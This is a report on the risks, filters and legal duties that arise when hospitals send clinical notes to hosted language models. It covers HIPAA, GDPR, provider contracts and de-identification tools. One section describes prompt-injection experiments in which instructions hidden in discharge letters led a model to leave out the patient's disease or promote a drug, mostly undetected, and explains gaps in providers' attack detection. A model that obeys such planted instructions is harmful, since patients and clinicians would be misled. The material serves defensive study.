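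A groundedness check might catch a diagnosis that the model made up, but it would miss a summary that left out an overdose, because everything in the summary could still match the record. It would also miss a dosing error copied from the note.

Using more models as reviewers isn't a reliable fix either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared single models with groups of three or more agents on exam questions and discharge notes, measuring unsupported or contradictory claims in the reasoning behind each answer. Of 36 comparisons, 12 showed a clear difference. The groups made more such claims in eight of these and fewer in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini.

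### Bias and other patients' details

Google defines hate speech as negative or harmful comments about a person's identity or protected attributes. That would cover an insult in a discharge letter, but probably not a calm sentence suggesting that a patient exaggerates her pain, even if the model wrote it only because of her race. A reader could seldom detect the bias from one letter, since the same sentence might be fair about someone else. To detect it, the hospital would have to compare what the model writes about similar patients from different groups.

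Patient-safety tests have begun to include bias. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient questions that covers discrimination, dangerous advice, misdiagnosis, misinformation and unlicensed practice. A language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The test covers answers to patients, so it doesn't measure how often a model writes biased summaries about them.

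Filters for personal information can recognise a name or record number, but they cannot detect whether it belongs in the document. A discharge letter should contain the patient's own details, and if it also includes her brother's diagnosis, the filter cannot detect that the diagnosis is someone else's. Amazon's filter can mask details or block the text. Google has a filter for sensitive personal information that customers cannot switch off, so a hospital using Gemini should test whether that filter blocks ordinary letters.

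The best protection against such mix-ups is to keep the wrong record out of the prompt. The review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* traces leaks between patients to weak separation of sessions, text left in memory, and search tools that fetch too many documents. It recommends monitoring for unusual queries and checking prompts and outputs for personal details. These defences suit a hosted model because it normally isn't trained on the hospital's notes.

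If a hospital trains a model on its own records, an attacker may also be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. One study in the review did this with a score of about 0.9 on small models trained for a particular task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while another found results close to guessing on large general models. Adding random noise during training reduces the risk, but the review warns that strong privacy protection often makes the model worse at clinical work. A content filter can't replace this protection, because a leaked patient history may contain no offensive language.

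### Instructions hidden in a record

Language models can't reliably separate the text they should work on from the instructions they should follow. If someone plants an instruction in a referral letter or a scanned form, the model may follow it, an attack known as prompt injection. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that planted instructions can also enter through plug-ins and other outside software without the user's knowledge.

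To test what a reader would notice, Hauke and colleagues added hidden instructions to 50 discharge letters from MIMIC and asked Google's Gemma 3 model to summarise the letters. The instructions aimed to make the model leave out the patient's disease. An automated judge that read only the summaries flagged 2 of the 50 in one version of the test and 1 of the 50 in another. Two physicians who checked a sample of the summaries also flagged almost none. The summaries were fluent and reassuring, so a content filter or a busy doctor would have found little to flag.

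A second tool translated the model's internal activity into words, and the judge flagged 49 and 45 of the 50 cases using that translation. The method did worse when the hidden instruction promoted a particular drug. In one version, the model recommended the drug in all 50 answers. The judge flagged none of these cases from the answers and seven from the translated internal activity. The method also requires access to the model's inner workings, which hospitals seldom have with a hosted model.

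#### Keeping attack detection when the harm filter goes

Checks on incoming text are the more practical defence. They detect 60–80% of injection attempts, according to earlier work that Hauke and colleagues cite. The three providers arrange these checks differently, which matters to a hospital removing the harm categories.

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* states that any Azure customer can turn attack detection on or off, whereas turning off the harm categories requires approval. A hospital with that approval can therefore turn off the harm categories and still keep detection of attacks by users, which is on by default, and add detection of attacks in documents. The document check works on text that the hospital's software has marked as a document. If the software pastes an outside letter into an ordinary message without marking it, the check may not apply to the letter, even though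 the control appears to be on.

Psychiatric text might occasionally trigger the check for attacks by users, because Microsoft lists a made-up conversation inside a single message as one attack pattern, and a therapy transcript has a similar form. If that happens, the hospital can set the check to label the text instead of blocking it, without needing approval. Microsoft also offers an extra layer called Spotlighting, which marks documents as less trustworthy to the model, but it lengthens the prompt and doesn't work for agents.

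On Amazon Bedrock, attack detection is one of the content filter's categories, so removing the whole filter also removes attack detection. A hospital should instead lower the strength of the categories that block clinical text and leave attack detection in place.

Google turns off the filters for its four harm categories by default in Gemini 2.5 and later models, so a hospital using one of these models may have no harm filter to remove. Google's *Safety settings*, which covers its developer service, lists attempts to bypass the rules as a separate reason for blocking a request. Google recommends its default protections only where nobody expects malicious input, and warns that determined attackers may still succeed. A hospital that accepts letters from outside can't safely assume that none of its input is malicious.

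### The comparison that would settle the question

No published study appears to have measured the harm from the same clinical task with a provider's own filter on and off. Li and colleagues tested separate moderation models, mostly on queries written as if by wrongdoers. ASTRA, the therapy-monitoring tool that needed a relaxed filter, had no comparison run under the default filter.

The closest clinical test, in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, used a filter built to catch medical errors. A language model checked advice to patients, and the researchers replaced any answer it judged wrong with a suggestion to ask the care team. The error rate fell from 31.9% to 10.8% for Mistral Large, but only from 6.5% to 5.2% for OpenAI's o3. The filter removed only one harmful error from o3's answers and one from GPT-4.1's. The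 researchers judged it impractical as a safety mechanism because too many harmful errors remained. Since a filter aimed at medical errors did so little for the stronger models, one aimed at violence and hate should do less.

Azure's annotate-only mode would make it fairly easy to run a better study of summaries. The hospital would send each note once, let every answer through and save the labels that show what the default filter would have blocked. Clinicians who could not see the labels would then rate every answer for the six kinds of harm. The hospital could calculate what share of harmful answers the filter would have stopped, and how many sound answers it would have blocked for each harmful one it stopped. The hospital should count blocked prompts and blocked completions separately, since it might relax the filter for only one of them.

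Such a study would have to be large. It would need about 96 harmful answers to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share that the filter stops. If 1% of answers are harmful, clinicians would have to rate about 9,600 answers to find that many. The hospital should also send some notes several times, because a filter may not block the same request every time, as happened in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*.

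Testing a chatbot for patients would require two groups, one with the filter and one without, because a blocked message changes the rest of the conversation. Actors with scripted histories could talk to both versions, so no real patient would be at risk. Clinicians would then judge whether each conversation ended with the right help.

### Three uses with different risks

Until someone runs that comparison, a hospital can reason from how it uses the answers. A simple formula shows what matters:

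extra harmful answers that reach patients = *N* × *h* × *c* × (1 − *r*)

Here *N* is the number of answers, *h* the share that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful answers the filter would have blocked, and *r* the share of those that a person would catch instead. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers a year, 0.1% are harmful, and the filter would block half of the harmful ones. Removing the filter lets 50 more harmful answers through. Five of those reach patients if a clinician reads every answer and catches nine in ten of the harmful ones, compared with all 50 if patients read the answers directly.

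#### Extracting fields from old notes

*Exploratory Analysis of Nationwide Japanese Patient Safety Reports on Suicide* used GPT-4o to answer questions about reports on inpatients with cancer who had attempted or died by suicide, such as whether the patient had shown signs of depression beforehand. It instructed the model to answer only "Yes" or "No". Neither answer can describe a method of suicide, so *c* is practically zero and removing the filter gives up almost no protection.

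The main danger is a wrong label, which no content filter detects. Researchers can measure how often this happens by comparing a sample of the model's labels with labels from human readers. They should still keep attack detection on if the notes include documents from outside sources.

#### Drafting text that a clinician signs

The overdose summary goes to a doctor before it can affect the patient. She will almost certainly notice a threat or sexual remarks, which the filter is best at catching. She may well miss a plausible wrong dose, but so would the filter. Removing the filter therefore adds little risk as long as she reads the draft.

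That condition needs checking. The researchers at Imperial asked doctors whether they would sign each summary, a demanding question because signing would make the doctor responsible for the whole text. Routine feedback is much sparser. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant inside the record system of an American academic hospital, where clinicians rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). They may have read many more carefully, but the hospital couldn't tell from the ratings. Checks that compare the draft with the record would help this doctor more than a filter for violent language.

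#### Answering patients directly

When a chatbot answers patients, nobody corrects the text before they read it, so *r* is zero. Some people who write to a mental health service will be in danger, and a few may ask for a lethal dose. A filter that catches only half of the explicit answers could still prevent a death. Patients and strangers can also try to get around the model's rules, which staff working through old notes have little reason to do.

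The filter still isn't enough for this use. *Safety and User Experience*, a randomised trial of a mental health tool, describes purpose-built checks on the model's input and output. One redirected off-topic messages, including attempts to override the instructions, and others reviewed each answer before the patient received it. A service for suicidal patients also needs a reliable route to a person, because the chatbots Liu and colleagues studied often failed to direct users to help in time.

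The hospital should also check what appears on the screen when the filter blocks an answer. A patient who has just written that she has taken an overdose needs to see an emergency number rather than the provider's error code.

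## What contracts and health privacy law require

HIPAA and European data protection law control who may use a patient's record, for what purpose and under what contract. Neither mentions content filters or abuse monitoring, so a hospital has to work out from those general rules whether a provider's staff may read the hospital's notes.

### When HIPAA allows research on identifiable records

The doctor who wants a summary of the overdose note needs no special permission, because HIPAA lets hospitals use PHI for treatment. Researchers do need permission, and HHS's *Research* describes two main ways to get it. Either the patient signs an authorisation, or a review board waives the need for one. The board is usually an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people at a US hospital or university.

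Authorisation is practical in a clinical trial, where researchers meet every patient, but hardly so in a study of 50,000 old psychiatric notes, so the researchers would ask for a waiver. The board can grant one if the study poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and needs both the waiver and PHI to be practicable. To show that the risk is minimal, the researchers need plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as early as the research allows. They must also promise in writing not to reuse the records or disclose them to anyone else, with a few exceptions such as disclosures the law requires.

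If researchers promise the board that nobody outside the project will see the notes, they may break that promise by using a service whose staff may read prompts flagged by abuse monitoring, even if the hospital has a BAA. HHS does not require the application to name the provider or its retention setting, but the board can't judge the risk properly without that information.

Researchers can also look through records to plan a study before they have a waiver, as long as they don't remove any PHI from the hospital. Testing a few prompts on real notes through a hosted model would probably break that condition. For research solely on patients who have died, which includes many studies of suicide, the hospital needs only the researcher's assurance that the records are necessary and, if it asks, proof of death. These records are still PHI, so the hospital needs a BAA with the provider.

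A researcher can also use a limited data set, which leaves out names and other direct identifiers. The researcher signs a data use agreement and must make any subcontractor that receives the data, including a model provider, accept the same restrictions.

#### How much of the record to send

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires a hospital to limit PHI to what the task needs. The rule does not apply when one clinician sends records to another for treatment, or when the patient has authorised the use. It probably applies when the hospital sends a note to a model provider, because the provider is not a clinician. If a patient has overdosed, for example, a summary for the family doctor needs to include the overdose, the drugs and the follow-up plan, but seldom the whole psychiatric history.

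For research under a waiver, HHS's *Research Uses and Disclosures* allows the hospital to rely on the board's documentation that the researcher has asked for no more than necessary.

HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026 that take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The law firm Fenwick explains that the 2021 proposal behind these changes would have added a care-coordination exception to the minimum-necessary rule. A hospital should read the final text before relying on that exception to send longer records.

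### What the business associate agreement must contain

A provider that promises to retain no data still needs a business associate agreement (BAA). HHS treats a cloud company as a business associate even if it holds only encrypted records and has no key to them. HHS exempts services that only carry information, as the postal service does, but a model provider has to process the information. HHS last reviewed this guidance in 2022 and does not discuss language models in it, though its definition easily covers them. A hospital that uses a cloud service for PHI without a BAA violates HIPAA. HHS has reached a settlement with one organisation that stored the records of more than 3,000 people this way.

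HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists the terms that HIPAA requires. The agreement must state what the provider may do with PHI and forbid any other use, except where the law requires it. The provider must safeguard the PHI, report breaches and other unauthorised uses, and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. It must help the hospital answer patients who ask to see their records, correct them or learn who has received them. It must let HHS inspect its practices and books. If it takes over one of the hospital's duties under the Privacy Rule, it must follow the rules for that duty. When the agreement ends, the provider must return or destroy the PHI if that is feasible. The hospital may end the agreement early if the provider breaks an important term.

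Two less prominent parts of the contract can determine whether the provider's staff may read flagged notes. HHS's sample contract lets the parties either list the permitted uses of PHI or refer to the main service agreement. If they refer to the service agreement, the hospital may have allowed the uses described in the provider's ordinary terms on abuse monitoring. An optional clause also lets the provider use PHI for its own "proper management and administration", which a provider could argue includes looking for misuse. A hospital that wants no human review should therefore have the contract explicitly exclude it.

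HIPAA does not require the provider to let customers audit its security, although a hospital can negotiate for this. However, under the regulation reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a hospital violates the rules if it knew of a pattern of serious breaches by its contractor and took no reasonable steps to end it.

#### Records of addiction treatment

A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects the records of federally assisted programmes that treat substance-use disorders. HHS brought it closer to HIPAA in 2024 but kept extra confidentiality protections, National Law Review reports. Programmes still generally need the patient's written consent to share records, even for treatment, and the regulation restricts their use against the patient in court. According to Fenwick, a hospital that doesn't run a treatment programme can still have duties under Part 2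 if such records pass through its systems.

Part 2 would not normally cover an emergency doctor's note about an overdose, but it may well cover a letter from a methadone clinic in the same chart. Software that sends the whole chart to a model will send that letter too. The hospital needs to mark records covered by Part 2 so that its software can hold them back until someone has checked the consent and the contract.

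### European duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. A hospital needs both a lawful basis under Article 6, which for a public hospital is often its public task, and an exception under Article 9. For the discharge summary, the exception would usually be the provision of care by staff under a duty of secrecy. For a study, it could be the patient's explicit consent or scientific research. The research exception requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as using no more data than necessary. Member states can add further conditions, so a study that is lawful in one country may need additional approval in another.

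The data-processing agreement under Article 28 resembles a BAA but goes further by requiring the provider to process the records only on the hospital's documented instructions and to allow audits. The provider also needs the hospital's permission to bring in subcontractors, and must delete or return the data when the service ends.

Abuse monitoring is harder to justify in Europe because the provider may use patient data only on the hospital's instructions. A provider that keeps notes to enforce its own rules may be deciding for itself why and how to use personal data, which would make it a "controller" responsible for that use. It would then need its own justifications under Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR, and Article 9 has no general condition for a company's business interests. The provider can argue that the hospital instructed it to monitor by signing the contract, and that monitoring helps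 keep the service secure, which the GDPR also requires. The security argument is stronger for automated checks than for staff reading a patient's history, because the checks achieve much of the same purpose with less intrusion. A hospital can avoid most of the dispute by choosing a setting without human review.

A hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes health data on a large scale. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures to reduce those risks. For a language model, it should cover the filter setting, the retention setting and what happens to flagged text. If the remaining risk is high, the hospital must consult its national regulator before it starts processing the data.

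The GDPR also limits transfers outside the European Economic Area. Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, remote access can count as a transfer, so a reviewer in California who opens a note stored in Frankfurt may be receiving one. The hospital can rely on a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or on standard contract clauses backed by an assessment of the destination's laws. In 2023, the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for companies in the United States that join a certification scheme, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

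Data stored in Europe may still be processed elsewhere. OpenAI can store and process text in a region covering the EEA and Switzerland. In the United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, it offers storage but not processing, so a London hospital's prompts may leave the country. A customer that chooses any region other than the United States also needs OpenAI's approval for one of its changed monitoring settings. A hospital that wants its data kept in Europe may therefore have to change its monitoring under OpenAI's terms, regardless of what the GDPR requires.

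### Does the law require filters or monitoring to be off?

HIPAA does not require a hospital to relax a provider's content filter. The filter raises little concern under HIPAA or the GDPR because it scores text automatically while the model is answering and, on Azure, stores nothing. A hospital may still have good clinical reasons to relax it.

Abuse monitoring needs more thought because it can involve storage and human review. HIPAA permits both if the BAA allows them and the provider protects the records. A hospital may still have to end human review because of another commitment, such as a promise to a review board, the licence for a data set like MIMIC or the provider's own terms.

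Providers' contract terms can differ widely under the same law. Under its March 2026 guide, which forms part of its BAA, OpenAI allows PHI on the API only if the account has modified abuse monitoring or ZDR, which it collectively calls "Modified Retention". Anthropic does not require ZDR from customers who choose its HIPAA-ready service, and does not allow both on one API account. Anthropic could not offer this arrangement if HIPAA itself required zero retention.

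OpenAI's position has also changed. The March guide requires a hospital to stop sending PHI if OpenAI withdraws Modified Retention, and it defines that term without mentioning the two fallback settings, Private Retention and Safety Retention. OpenAI's later documentation allows PHI under both settings, even though OpenAI keeps some of the text under each. A hospital that OpenAI moves to either setting should get written confirmation that its BAA still applies, because the guide is part of the contract and the later web documentation may not be.

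The March guide also restricts Modified Retention to PHI unless the customer has signed separate terms. Properly de-identified records are not PHI, so a research team that works with them may need OpenAI's approval for that project even if the hospital already has the setting for its wards.

The hospital still has its own security duties when monitoring is off. HIPAA requires a risk analysis, and the GDPR requires security suited to the risk. If the provider no longer reads the text to look for misuse, the hospital should record what it will do instead.

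### What a signed contract leaves open

A BAA covers particular services in a particular account. The table gives some examples from the two companies' documentation.

| What the hospital uses | Does the company's BAA cover it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API with live web search | No |
| OpenAI's API with web search limited to stored pages | It can, if both the organisation and the project have ZDR |
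| ChatGPT Business, or a doctor's personal ChatGPT account | No |
| Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API with web search | Yes, apart from an optional filtering feature |
| Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API, fetching a web page by its address | No, and the request returns an error |
| Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API with a connection to outside software | Not for data sent to the outside company |

Small technical choices can take a request outside the BAA. For example, the preview version of OpenAI's web search tool ignores the setting that limits searches to stored pages, so a programmer who calls that version gets live search even with the limit set. Anthropic covers several API features, including web search, only under BAAs that customers accepted after 1 April 2026, so a hospital with an older BAA may have less protection than the current list of covered features suggests.

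OpenAI forbids PHI in support requests, so staff reporting that the content filter blocked a note can't send a screenshot that shows patient information. They have to describe the problem without the patient's text or write a fictional note that triggers the same error.

#### Accounts and resellers

Anthropic's BAA covers only the organisation that accepted it, meaning the account Anthropic set up under that name, so a hospital's agreement does not cover a university department with its own account. OpenAI activates Modified Retention separately for each organisation number and holds the customer responsible for sending PHI only through projects where it is active.

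A hospital that buys a model from a reseller usually relies on the reseller's contract, so it needs a BAA with Amazon to use Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft's Foundry is an exception. Anthropic covers Claude on Foundry if the hospital has signed Anthropic's BAA and has the HIPAA configuration on its Azure subscription, so a BAA with Microsoft would not be enough for that coverage. Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service from Bedrock, has no HIPAA-ready option.

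#### Staff misuse and suspension

Supervising hospital staff remains the hospital's job, not the provider's. OpenAI's March guide makes the customer responsible for its own tools and procedures to monitor users, which includes catching a researcher who looks up a neighbour's psychiatric history. When HHS investigates a failure, it also considers whether the customer neglected a security control that the contract assigned to it.

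Besides withdrawing its approval of Modified Retention, OpenAI may suspend access or end the BAA on notice if it finds or reasonably suspects serious violations. HHS regards a cloud company that blocks a customer's access to the customer's own PHI as making a forbidden use of it under HIPAA. This protects the hospital's access to notes the provider has stored, but it does not require the provider to keep writing summaries. OpenAI tells customers to keep their own backups and not to use its services to hold official patient records, so the finished discharge summary belongs in the hospital's system.

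### A valid agreement and an uncovered feature

Suppose a research team has a review board's waiver to study self-harm in the notes of 400 patients. The hospital subscribes to Claude Enterprise, has accepted Anthropic's BAA and has applied the extra settings that extend the BAA to Claude Code. The team uses Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs, to sort the notes by method of self-harm.

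Anthropic's business associate agreement (BAA) covers Claude Code in a terminal but not Anthropic's extension for the code editor VS Code. One researcher works with patient notes in the terminal, and the BAA covers her work. Her colleague opens the same notes in VS Code with the extension, which sends the records of 400 patients to a product outside the BAA. He sees no error, and he signs in with the same kind of account and uses the same model. The extension even receives the hospital's HIPAA settings.

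HIPAA treats an unauthorised disclosure as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that it compromised the records. The hospital has to consider how sensitive and identifiable the notes are, who received them, whether anyone actually viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk since. Psychiatric notes with names count heavily against the hospital. In its favour, the recipient already protects PHI for the hospital and might confirm that nobody read the notes and they have been deleted. The hospital could reasonably decide either way, but it has to write down its reasons.

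If the covered entity can't show a low probability that the records were compromised, it must notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects fewer than 500 patients, it can wait until after the end of the calendar year to report to HHS. If it affects 500 or more, it must notify HHS when it notifies the patients. The researchers should also inform the review board, since they had promised not to disclose the records to anyone else.

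A different filter setting would not have prevented any of this. The hospital could have blocked the extension on its computers or listed the approved tools in the study plan. Anthropic advises administrators to tell staff which available features the BAA does not cover. The BAA also excludes Claude Code sessions that pass through a gateway, so a hospital that routes sessions through its own system to improve oversight could lose the agreement's protection.

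### When a court orders the provider to keep text

A court order overrides a provider's promise to delete text. The largest legal hold (a duty to preserve possible evidence) so far for a language model came from a copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers argued that users' chats might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles and that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. A district judge upheld the order in June.

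The order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers who used ZDR endpoints. A doctor who had pasted the overdose note into a personal account that June could delete the chat from her screen, but OpenAI had to keep a copy. OpenAI had no stored prompts to preserve from a hospital that used ZDR endpoints. OpenAI did not list modified abuse monitoring among the exemptions, so the order could have covered conversations that a hospital had saved through the API under that setting.

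OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified. In January 2026, a district judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

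HIPAA allows for such conflicts. HHS cites a legal duty to retain records as an example of why a provider might not feasibly be able to return or destroy PHI when a contract ends. The BAA's protections then have to continue for as long as the provider holds the records, and the provider may use the records only for the purpose that prevents their destruction. European hospitals face a further difficulty because, under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order alone is not sufficient grounds for a transfer. Few hospitals could persuade a provider to resist a court on their behalf, but hospitals can ask for a contract term that requires prompt notice of any legal hold on their patients' records, unless the court forbids it.

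## Removing identifiers before the record is sent

A hospital can remove the identifying details from a note before sending it, so that it relies less on the provider's promises about storage and staff access. If a reviewer then opened the overdose note, or a court ordered the provider to keep it, the text would still describe an overdose but wouldn't name the woman. HIPAA doesn't require this step if the hospital has a BAA with the provider, but a note de-identified to HIPAA's standard is no longer PHI and can be sent to a provider without a BAA.

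### HIPAA's two standards

Under Safe Harbor, the simpler standard, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to her relatives, household or employer. These include names, telephone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. Ages under 90 can stay. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify her.

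The last item on the list covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) argue that this includes the names of hospital buildings and local shorthand such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. Staff recognise these at once, but a general-purpose tool may miss them.

The other standard, Expert Determination, does not list identifiers to remove. Instead, a person with suitable statistical training must find that the risk of the recipient identifying a patient is very small, even with other information the recipient could reasonably get, and document the reasons. The hospital can then keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, if the expert accepts them.

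The University of California, San Francisco, had an outside audit of this sort done on Philter, the masking tool from Norgeot and colleagues. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) reports that the university has since opened more than 130 million notes from 2.75 million patients to over 600 researchers. The auditors found no leftover identifiers in the 17 categories other than dates. They estimated that altered dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk, or up to about 690 people.

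### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in Europe

Under the GDPR, data are pseudonymous if they can be linked to a person only with extra information stored separately, such as a key that links codes to names. Pseudonymous data are still personal data, whereas anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A note that meets Safe Harbor can therefore remain personal data in Europe, for instance because the hospital still holds the original.

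The main ruling on passing such data to another party is EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to an outside firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told these people about the firm.

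The EU Court of Justice held that the status of pseudonymous data depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The same file can therefore be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient. However, Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the court assessed the duty to inform people about recipients of their data from the sender's side, at the time of collection. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU bodies, but those rules define personal data and pseudonymisation as the GDPR does, so Baker Botts, in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, expects the ruling to carry direct weight for private companies too.

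If a hospital replaces the woman's name with a code and keeps the key, the note is still personal data for the hospital, so the duties described in the last section still apply. The hospital also has to tell patients that the provider is a recipient. The provider may be able to argue that the note is not personal data for the provider, but the hospital would be rash to drop the data-processing agreement on that basis. Software misses some names, and a note with a name left in it is personal data for the provider too.

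Regulators have not settled how far anyone can rely on the ruling. The European Data Protection Board adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The board has also opposed a proposal to write parts of the ruling into the GDPR, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* notes.

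### How the software works

De-identification software finds identifiers and deletes or replaces them. The oldest tools use rules and dictionaries. A rule can match a record number by its length, and a dictionary can list common surnames. Trained classifiers learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers, so they can use the rest of the sentence to distinguish "Rose" the patient's name from "rose" the flower. A general language model can do the same job from written instructions.

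Deletion is simple, but it removes clinical meaning. If the software blanks out two dates, nobody can tell whether the woman came back to hospital after two days or two years. Replacement avoids this. Posada, Datta and Desai (2026), in *TIDE 2.0*, show how their software from Stanford changes a fictional note:

| Original detail | Substitute | What the substitute preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Patient John Smith | Flynn Singleton | One name for him across all his notes |
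| Record number 15851368 | 15068153 | The length of the number |
| 03/15/2023 and 03/29/2023 | 03/25/2023 and 04/08/2023 | The 14 days between the two dates |
| Stanford Health Care | Unity Ridge Community Hospital | The fact that it is a hospital |

The software moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. It chooses substitute names and numbers with a secret key, so the same original produces the same substitute until the hospital changes the key. Replacement also helps hide identifiers that the software misses, because a real surname is harder to pick out among invented surnames than among black bars.

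Vague dates and young ages need more care. Hellemans and colleagues' software, MedDeID, treats "May 2023" as the whole month. If it moves the patient's dates forward by ten days, it writes "May/June 2023", because choosing one day would add precision the note lacked. It also keeps more precise ages for small children, since recording a two-month-old's age as "0 years" is of little use to a paediatrician.

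Replacing an identifier with a realistic substitute can introduce a false fact. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kocaman, Ul Haq and Talby, 2023) gives an example in which "Jane is a 48-year-old nurse from Memphis" becomes "Gina is a 45-year-old teacher from Fresno". If Jane had taken an overdose, her job might explain how she got the drug, but a model reading the altered note could not make that connection. A label such as "PROFESSION" would at least show that her job had been removed.

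The family doctor needs the patient's real name in the discharge summary. The hospital's software can keep a list of the substitutions it made in each note and reverse them when the completion comes back. That list is also PHI, and the software has to give each person a different substitute. In a test of TIDE 2.0 on 20,000 invented names, 3.3% got the same substitute as another name. Among numbers of three to five digits, more than a third shared a substitute. Posada and colleagues designed the tool for research collections, where a shared substitute merges two identities without revealing either. In a letter about a real patient, reversing a shared substitute could insert the wrong person's name.

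### How many identifiers the tools find

Recall is the share of identifiers that a tool finds, and precision is the share of the text it removes that was identifying. Most researchers put recall first because a missed identifier exposes a patient, while an unnecessary removal damages the note.

The best current independent evidence comes from Palacios and colleagues, who declared no competing interests. They ran eight language models and two purpose-built tools on 100 real notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance of recall (96.0%) and precision (88.3%). DeepSeek V3.2 found more identifiers (98.3%) but removed 2,264 pieces of text that the annotators had not marked, compared with 679 for Sonnet. TiDE, the older Stanford tool that TIDE 2.0 replaces, found 75.9%, but the researchers ran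 it without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses.

When Palacios and colleagues added local shorthand, building names and pager numbers to Sonnet's instructions, it found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed. The annotators had missed some too. The models had removed 414 pieces of text that looked like local identifiers but that the annotators hadn't marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them judged all 49 to be real. The researchers then corrected the marking of the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most. On those notes, Sonnet's recall with its original instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output was much the same. The drop would be smaller across all 100 notes, because these ten were the worst marked. Still, a published recall may be high partly because the annotators missed identifiers.

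Most other recent figures come from people who make one of the tools tested. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared his own free tool, DeidSharp, with five others. He used real nursing notes with substituted identifiers, and MIMIC discharge summaries whose blanks he had filled with invented details. Kocaman, Santas and colleagues (2025), in *Can Zero-Shot Commercial API's Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text De-Identification?*, compared the product of their employer, John Snow Labs, with three rivals on only 48 notes.

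In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it found 98% of the personal details in PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic, non-clinical text.

| Tool | Test set | Recall | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 children's cancer notes | 96.0% | Palacios and colleagues |
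| OpenMed PII | The same notes | 80.1% | Palacios and colleagues |
| DeidSharp, most thorough setting | Nursing notes; discharge summaries | 98.9%; 95.3% | Burkin, its developer |
| Privacy Filter | The same two sets | 32.9%; 28.8% | Burkin, developer of a rival |
| Privacy Filter | PII-Masking-300k | 98.0% | OpenAI, its developer |
| TIDE 2.0 | Stanford notes; notes from another institution | 88%; 77% | Posada and colleagues, its developers |
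| MedDeID | Dutch-language hospital notes; general-practice notes | 98.9%; 87.0% | Hellemans and colleagues, its developers |
| John Snow Labs | 48 clinical notes | 97% | Kocaman and colleagues, its vendor |
| Azure Health Data Services | The same 48 notes | 92% | Kocaman and colleagues, a competitor |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | The same 48 notes | 85% | Kocaman and colleagues, a competitor |
| GPT-4o | The same 48 notes | 77% | Kocaman and colleagues, a competitor |

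A hospital can't rank the tools from this table, because the researchers scored them differently. On the notes from another institution, TIDE 2.0 scores 77% if it has to cover at least 80% of an identifier and label it correctly, and 82% if covering half the identifier is enough. It covers 95% of the identifying characters if labels are ignored. Burkin used the most lenient rule, counting any overlap as a find.

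#### Privacy Filter on clinical notes

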